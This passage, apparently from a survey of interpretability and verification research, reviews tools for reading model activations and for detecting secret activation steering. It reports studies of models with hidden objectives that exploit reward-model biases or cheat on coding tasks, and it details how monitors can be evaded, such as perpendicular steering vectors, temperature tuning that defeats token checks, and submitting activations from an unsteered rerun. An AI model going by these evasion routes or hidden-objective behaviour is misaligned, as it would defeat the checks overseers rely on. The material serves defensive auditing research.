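
The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it gave a lower rate of awareness than the model's own statements did. It sampled only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remark about a test did not mention a test.

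### Steering the awareness up and down

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect this belief and checked whether their measure changed too. They subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a matched prompt telling the model that it was in a test. They then added the resulting vector at every layer, scaled to 0.1 times the typical length of a middle-layer activation. On all six evaluations, adding the vector raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it, including on two exam-style benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several differences were within the noise.

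As with the J-lens measure of test awareness, the steering result is weak evidence about belief, because the NLA may just be describing the added vector. The rewritten prompts avoid this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure and the belief move in the same direction.

A tool that describes a steering vector would help someone detect steering. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) injected 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and tested whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could name them. Their NLA, trained on layer 24, named the injected concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 activations than from layer 24. A version that received 28 layers at once also did better, partly because those included the injection layer. An auditor who doesn't know where a vector was injected could therefore miss it by reading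 the wrong layer. If a description mentions the ocean, the auditor also can't tell from it whether that concept came from the prompt or from a steering vector.

### Does the model use what the descriptions mention?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned descriptions into steering vectors. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed the reward to a penalty in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

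The edit mentioned neither a particular number nor the word "odd", so the result is decent evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Plausible text that the activation does not support

The main weakness of NLAs is that they make things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Auditors can catch such errors by reading the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model is thinking.

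The broad themes in a description are right more often than the names and quotations. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) trace the problem to the training signal. A good reconstruction shows that the text is sufficient to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. If naming a certain Korean king helps the reconstructor find the right kind of activation, the verbaliser is rewarded even if the passage never mentions him. This fits another result of the deletion test, in which false claims related to the topic contributed more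 to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

Researchers have tried two changes to the training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reward descriptions for capturing the whole range of activations compatible with them, instead of a single best guess. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this curbed the growth of made-up claims during training. (In the Claude NLAs the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat.)

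Bazzani and Mossing instead added a short final phase in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became much more accurate but named injected concepts less often, possibly because the judge checked claims against the text, where an injected concept doesn't appear. So training a tool to agree with the text could make it worse at detecting steering.

NLAs can still reveal information that a model has but fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period, using 32 wordings of each question. With almost every wording, it guessed better from the NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the writer's text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, so a stronger model would not have needed the NLA. They also cite a study in which several activation-reading tools,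 including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. These tools might be more useful for detecting steering, because the vector adds nothing to the prompt.

### Tools that answer questions about activations

With an NLA, the auditor can't choose what the description covers, but other tools let the auditor ask questions about the activations. For *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a copy of Llama-3-8B as a decoder on 16,732 examples, each of which pairs activations with a question and its answer. In one example, the prompt tells the model to imagine it is a pirate and asks for the colour of the sky. The question about the activations is how the assistant will speak, and the answer is "Like a pirate". In part of the training, the decoder receives only the activations for the question about the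 sky, so it can't copy the instruction and has to use what attention has carried forward.

In a test of the decoder, an assistant was told to play one of 25 scientists, and the decoder received only the activations from the user's messages. It identified the scientist correctly 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which was given the full conversation.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) expanded the training to about a million examples by adding yes/no questions about texts and the task of predicting the words before or after an activation. The test models included 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that each gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On versions of Llama-3.3-70B that secretly followed encoded instructions, the scores were 59% and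 52%.

Oracles often guess wrong, and they rarely express uncertainty because nobody trained them to. The question can also suggest the answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can easily guess "yes", whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into oracles and found that simple rewording shifted their scores by about 10% either way.

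Auditors can also apply these tools to the difference between two models' activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models with a secret word. An NLA applied to the difference revealed the word for most of the models. Subtraction removes whatever the two models share, but it requires an unmodified copy of the model.

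### Hidden objectives in the J-lens

The J-lens produces a list of words rather than sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it to a model that secretly exploited biases it believed reward models had, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. The researchers read the activations at the start of the model's replies to ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?" and a request for a banana bread recipe. "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words, but never did so in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word.

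A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, including a request for a credit card number validator, the researchers started the reply with "I" and read the J-lens at that token. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked in the top ten, which almost never happened in the baseline model. Prompts unrelated to coding gave no signal.

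In both tests, the researchers knew the secret and chose the words to count. In the hidden-objective model, most of the top words were unremarkable, such as "assistant" and "chat", and someone without a hypothesis might have skipped "reward". The deception words also appeared before the second model had practised any cheating, when it had only trained on documents about it. The J-lens might therefore have detected a subject that was common in the model's training documents, as well as an intention. Testing a model trained on documents that describe cheating as something it refuses to do would help to separate the two.

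Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test with the same hidden objective, implanted in Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, an AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. It succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. This result depended on some prior knowledge, because the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer described individual quirks but not the idea behind them.

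The four kinds of tool require different things from an auditor:

| Tool | What the auditor must know first | Cost | False alarms and other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The property, with labelled examples | Very low | Can respond to anything that accompanied the property in the examples |
| Activation oracle | What to ask | About 10 GPU-hours of training for Qwen3-8B, 90 for Llama-3.3-70B | Frequent confident wrong guesses; sensitive to wording |
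| NLA | Which layer to read | About 580 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, then about 500 tokens of text per activation | Many false details; flagged awareness of testing in under 1% of real chats |
| J-lens | Which words would be suspicious | One calculation over 1,000 passages, then one matrix multiplication per layer | Some unintelligible word lists; no "reward" or "bias" in the baseline model |

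At 500 tokens per description, describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce this number by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. Averaging made signals spread over many tokens, such as an invented fact, easier to find until the averaging window grew too wide. It also weakened the signal of a secret word that was visible mainly at one token. A vector added at every token should therefore survive averaging better than one added at a single token.

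### Function vectors and the logit lens

The tools above look for concepts, but a steering vector can also encode a task. If a prompt contains the pairs dog → perro and cat → gato followed by another English word, a model will usually translate that word into Spanish. A *function vector* is the average activation at the end of prompts with such examples minus the average for prompts without them. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

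Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built function vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf tested whether vectors from one wording of a task worked on another, in 4,032 pairs, and whether the logit lens could find the right answer in the unsteered model. Either method counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10%. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering succeeded in ten, and only the lens in three. For capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, the best steering reached 88% accuracy, while the right answer was among the lens's top ten words in no more than 5.6% of cases.

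The vectors were no easier to read. Under the logit lens, even those with over 90% accuracy produced fragments such as "deo" and "aber" instead of answers. The vectors seem to contain something like an instruction that the later layers carry out.

A monitor, however, would read the steered model. When Nadaf applied the lens after steering, the results differed between model families. In a version of Mistral-7B, the share of object colours that the lens could find rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama, the share of capitals it could find reached only 7.8%. *Steerable but Not Decodable* concludes that tools that translate activations into vocabulary cannot detect such interventions in the most widely used model families.

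The scoring makes that conclusion less certain. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but the logit lens counted as successful only if it showed the answer's first token. At the last layer, the logit lens is the same as the model's output step, so it should show "Paris" there if the model is about to output "Paris". If the lens misses the answer even at that layer, some outputs scored as correct probably began with a different token.

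A tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each number in the activation before applying the output step, did little to recover the missing answers, closing only 1 of 14 gaps. Nadaf then trained small neural networks on the correct answers, with shuffled answers as a control, and these recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Because the networks read unsteered activations, they show whether the answer was present before the vector was added, but not whether the vector leaves a trace. Ferrara's probes identified vectors almost perfectly when trained on labelled examples of steering, and the same approach might work for function vectors.

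Nadaf did not test the J-lens or NLAs. Function vectors worked best at about layers 2 to 8 of 32, where J-lens readings are mostly noise, so the J-lens would have to detect their effects in later layers.

Tools trained on ordinary activations might also struggle with the size of steering vectors. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared function vectors with the change that correct examples naturally cause at the same layer. In the two settings they tested, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and vectors of natural size had little effect. The steered activations may therefore be unlike any in the tools' training data, although a vector that long might be easy to detect by its length alone.

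### Why watching one direction is not enough

The simplest monitor measures the activation along one named direction and raises an alarm when the value passes a threshold. Like the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained, it misses vectors at right angles to the direction it was built to detect, even if they greatly change the model's behaviour. The monitor is therefore reliable only if every vector that produces the behaviour points roughly along that direction.

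Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is not the case. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian from that layer to the output. If some direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any amount of v₀ will do, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and nobody can tell from the behaviour alone which one someone used.

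If v₀ is orthogonal to v, a monitor that measures activations along v gives the same reading for v + v₀ as for v, so adding v₀ would not necessarily evade the monitor. The monitor fails when the new vector's component along v is much smaller than v.

A second experiment, more relevant to that case, compared two vectors for each of five traits, such as politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One vector was a difference of means, and the other was the direction of greatest variation. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores under the two vectors differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. At a similarity of 0.2, the second vector would have to be five times as long as the first to trigger an alarm set for the first. For sentiment in Llama, where the similarity was −0.54, the second vector would push the reading away from the alarm threshold.

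The comparison gives the difference between the two vectors' effects but doesn't compare either with no steering, so two vectors that both did little would also look equivalent. "The same effect" refers only to the trait scores. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector changed the next-word scores about as much as the original steering had.

Nadaf cites other researchers who found over 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all caused the same behaviour. A monitor could check all 800 directions, but if each one gave a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless texts, independently of the others, about 55% of those texts would trigger at least one false alarm.

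## Checking whether activations were edited

An auditor who doesn't know which directions to watch can still ask whether anyone altered the computation, since answering that doesn't require knowing what the steering vector represents. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could have produced, which gives reason to think the question can be answered.

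### Activations that no prompt can produce

The function from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that some points in activation space can't be produced by any prompt. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so there are finitely many prompts, and each gives one vector per token position. The space of possible vectors is continuous, so the natural activations, those that prompts produce, are isolated points with gaps between them. A steering vector moves an activation off its point, and the result would look natural only if it landed exactly on another of these points.

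Let r̃ᵢ be a steered activation at position i of one prompt, and r′ₖ an unsteered activation at position k of another prompt, in the same layer. The theorem is

P(r̃ᵢ = r′ₖ) = 0

where the probability is over the random weights that the model had before training. Exceptions can exist, but they are as rare as drawing one exact number from a continuous range.

The proof looks at the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights Θ:

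g(Θ) = ‖r′ₖ − r̃ᵢ‖²

If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so finding one setting of the weights where g is nonzero proves that it is nonzero for almost all settings. Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for each case by switching off most of the network. They rely on an earlier result that a finite number of ordinary training steps does not undo such properties.

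A difference-of-means vector needs a separate proof because it depends on the same weights. The proof assumes that each set of contrasting prompts has at least two members, that the prompts vary in length, and that no position holds the same token throughout a set. Chat prompts violate the last assumption as stated, since they all open with the same formatting tokens. A weaker assumption seems to be enough, because tokens that both sets share cancel in the subtraction.

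An attacker could set the vector to the exact difference between two natural activations, making the edited activation match a natural one at one position. The activations would then almost surely diverge at the next position. But this result covers only a single fixed vector. Someone who edits every position separately could copy in the activations of a different prompt, so each edited activation would be one that a prompt can produce.

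### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They steered each model either against refusal or towards an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts per vector. An algorithm called SipIt tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and moved on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but found no match for steered activations in any model or test prompt, even at the first position.

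The nearest tokens were usually those of the original prompt, and raising the steering strength did not bring the activations closer to other tokens. The model behaved normally when it received this reconstructed prompt without steering.

SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so another test used longer prompts that began with up to 64 harmful questions and their steered answers. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones, so the similar behaviour had a different internal cause. These searches cover a tiny share of possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof.

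### Why the theorem does not supply a detector

The theorem is about exact equality between real numbers, but computers round them. An unsteered run on a different graphics processor (GPU) gives slightly different activations, which may not match those from any prompt on the checker's machine. A test for exact matches could therefore flag unsteered runs as well as steered ones. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered activation can come to a natural one.

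Rounding also weakens the counting argument. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more prompts than possible activation vectors, so some prompts must share one. The findings still held in a version of Llama with weights rounded to 4 bits, but the proof does not cover that case.

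In most audits, the checker knows the prompt, so they only need to determine whether that prompt produced the activations, not whether some other prompt could have.

### Rerunning the transcript

Someone with trusted weights and the full transcript, including any hidden system prompt, can run the transcript through an unsteered model in one pass. This gives the probability of every token and the activations at every position, which can be compared with those from the original run.

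Suppose the checker suspects a particular steering vector and reruns the transcript with and without it. Each token t then adds log(q(t)/p(t)) to the evidence for steering, where q is its probability with the vector and p its probability without. As an illustration with an invented figure, let the vector shift the output by 0.02 nats per token on average (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). Evidence of 1,000 to 1 then takes

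ln(1000) / 0.02 ≈ 345 tokens

At 345 tokens, the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1 only on average, so roughly half of steered transcripts would fall short. For small shifts, the variance of the evidence is about twice its mean, so reaching 1,000 to 1 in 95% of steered transcripts would take about 815 tokens.

A checker who does not know the vector needs more text, because they cannot calculate q. With a list of a million equally likely candidates, one may fit well by luck, so the requirement rises to ln(1000 × 1,000,000) / 0.02, or about 1,036 tokens. The list also has to contain a vector close to the real one. Even then, the best fit may not be the vector someone used, since Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that different vectors can have the same effect.

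Without a list, the checker can only test whether the tokens are less probable than they should be. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) showed how to defeat this test by adjusting a degraded model's temperature until the average log-probability matched the undegraded model's. Detection then fell to near chance.

Their own method avoids the problem by fixing the randomness. Many systems choose the token i with the largest value of

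ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number generated from a seed. A checker who knows the seed can work out which token the honest model would have chosen. Their score, Token-DiFR, measures how far the actual token fell behind that choice. This requires no guess about the vector, because any edit that changes enough tokens leaves a trace.

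### Noise between machines

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. That order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and gave 80 different outputs. In their own experiments, over 98% of tokens still matched between machines that ran the model as claimed and shared a seed.

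The checker has to tolerate this variation, so it can miss small changes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Token-DiFR detected a model with weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But when the provider and checker of Qwen3-30B-A3B used different types of GPU, its main score could not reliably detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. On matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change.

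Activations give stronger evidence than tokens because they can differ even when the tokens are the same. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a compact record of the 128 largest values in the final layer, because rounding affects large values least. In Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent (the part of a number that sets its rough size) matched in 99.5% of these values, compared with 91.5% across the whole vector. TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in the paper's tests, with no false alarms.

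Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold misses subtler changes such as rounded weights. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, stores a random projection of the activations and detected weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly from two tokens.

Neither study tested activation steering. The large doses in the pain experiments probably change activations far more than rounding does, but the small doses that made Claude cheat more often would be harder to detect. The check must also record a layer after the edit, because earlier layers at the same position will look normal.

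Karvonen and colleagues point out a more serious weakness of activation records. The records show that the unmodified model would produce these activations when it reads the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with steering, run the finished text through the unmodified model, and submit the activations from that second run. A provider that rounds weights to save money has little reason to pay for the second run, but one that steers in secret might pay for it. Checking the tokens against a seed that the customer chose would show whether the unmodified model wrote the text.

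### Looking for unusual activations

Anomaly detection compares activations with those from known clean runs, so it does not require rerunning each transcript. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested it on steering in two models that process images and text (*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*). They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's activations and the next layer's, and trained an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, on clean inputs only.

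| Model and effect of steering | Steered inputs detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, refuses ordinary questions | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |
| BLIP, retrieves different images | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |

These are good results for a detector that had never seen a steered example, whereas the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained recognised only familiar kinds of vector. But the vectors were strong, and the clean inputs came from the same kind of task as the steered ones. In the Qwen test, a particular word in the question switched the vector on, and the clean questions did not contain that word. Testing questions with the word but no vector would have shown how much the word itself affected the detector's results.

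The false-alarm rate matters most if steering is rare. If one request in 1,000 is steered, about 4% of the alarms from a detector with the Qwen rates would be correct. If a provider steers every request, checking a handful of them would be enough to reveal it.

Some effective edits may look ordinary. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write out the state of a puzzle after each move. They then shifted the model's internal record of one state by the average difference between two real states, without changing the text. The model computed its next step from the altered state in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another. An outlier detector could easily miss such an edit, because it moves the activation towards a value that the model produces naturally. Rerunning the model on the same text should reveal the edit, because the edited activation would be wrong for that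 text.

### Traces in the text

Steering can also leave a trace in the text that a checker can detect using only the text and the model's weights. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B with one of two random vectors while it continued news articles, then fed the texts to the unsteered model. Comparing its activations with the two vectors identified the right one for 84.6% of texts, against 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 99.1%, or 89.3% after another model had paraphrased the texts.

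In this test, the checker knew both vectors and knew that one of them had been active. Ardoin and colleagues say that telling steered text from ordinary text is harder. The traces also do not carry over between model families, so detection across families falls to chance.

### Who can run each check

| Who | What they can run | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or provider with live access | Every check, including direct comparison of activations before and after each layer | Whether outsiders should trust the result |
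| Auditor with weights and transcript | Token comparison, preferably with the seed; tests for known vectors | What caused a mismatch; effects smaller than the noise |
| Auditor who also receives recorded activations | Fingerprint comparison and anomaly detection | Whether the recordings come from the run that wrote the text |
| User with text only | Statistical comparison with other answers | Whether a change came from steering, new weights or a hidden prompt |

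The last limit is that text alone cannot, even in principle, distinguish a steered model from an unsteered one that produces the same probabilities. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, considers a provider whose model gives each next token a probability P, but who wants to serve different probabilities Q. The provider can add log(Q/P) to the model's scores, as long as P is above zero wherever Q is, or serve another model that already produces Q. Both methods give the same probabilities, so no amount of text can distinguish them. A steered model also outputs a set of probabilities, so the same argument applies to steering.

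Users of an open-weight model can download the weights and rerun the model to check the provider's answers. They can request answers at temperature zero, which avoids the need for a random seed, but a dishonest provider could switch off steering for those requests. Users of a closed model have to trust someone else to do the rerun, and *VeriLLM* (2025) criticises TOPLOC for needing such a trusted party.

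Cryptographic proofs would remove that need, but Ong and colleagues estimate that one existing system would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) aims for a check that needs less computation and neither reruns the model nor exposes its internal states. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers secure hardware that certifies which code and weights are running, but providers would have to adopt it. Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, the certificate must cover the code as well as the weights to rule out steering.

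### Influences learned in training

All the reruns compare the original computation with one that uses weights the checker trusts. If training has built an influence into those weights, the rerun reproduces it and finds no mismatch. For example, adding a constant vector to a layer's activations at every token is exactly equivalent to adding a bias term to that layer, so a rerun can't detect the vector if the trusted weights already include that bias.

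For such cases, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then looking for prompts on which the two models still differ. This can expose a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances, as long as the training text doesn't include those circumstances. If an influence acts on every prompt, the reference model would learn it too, and the comparison would miss it.
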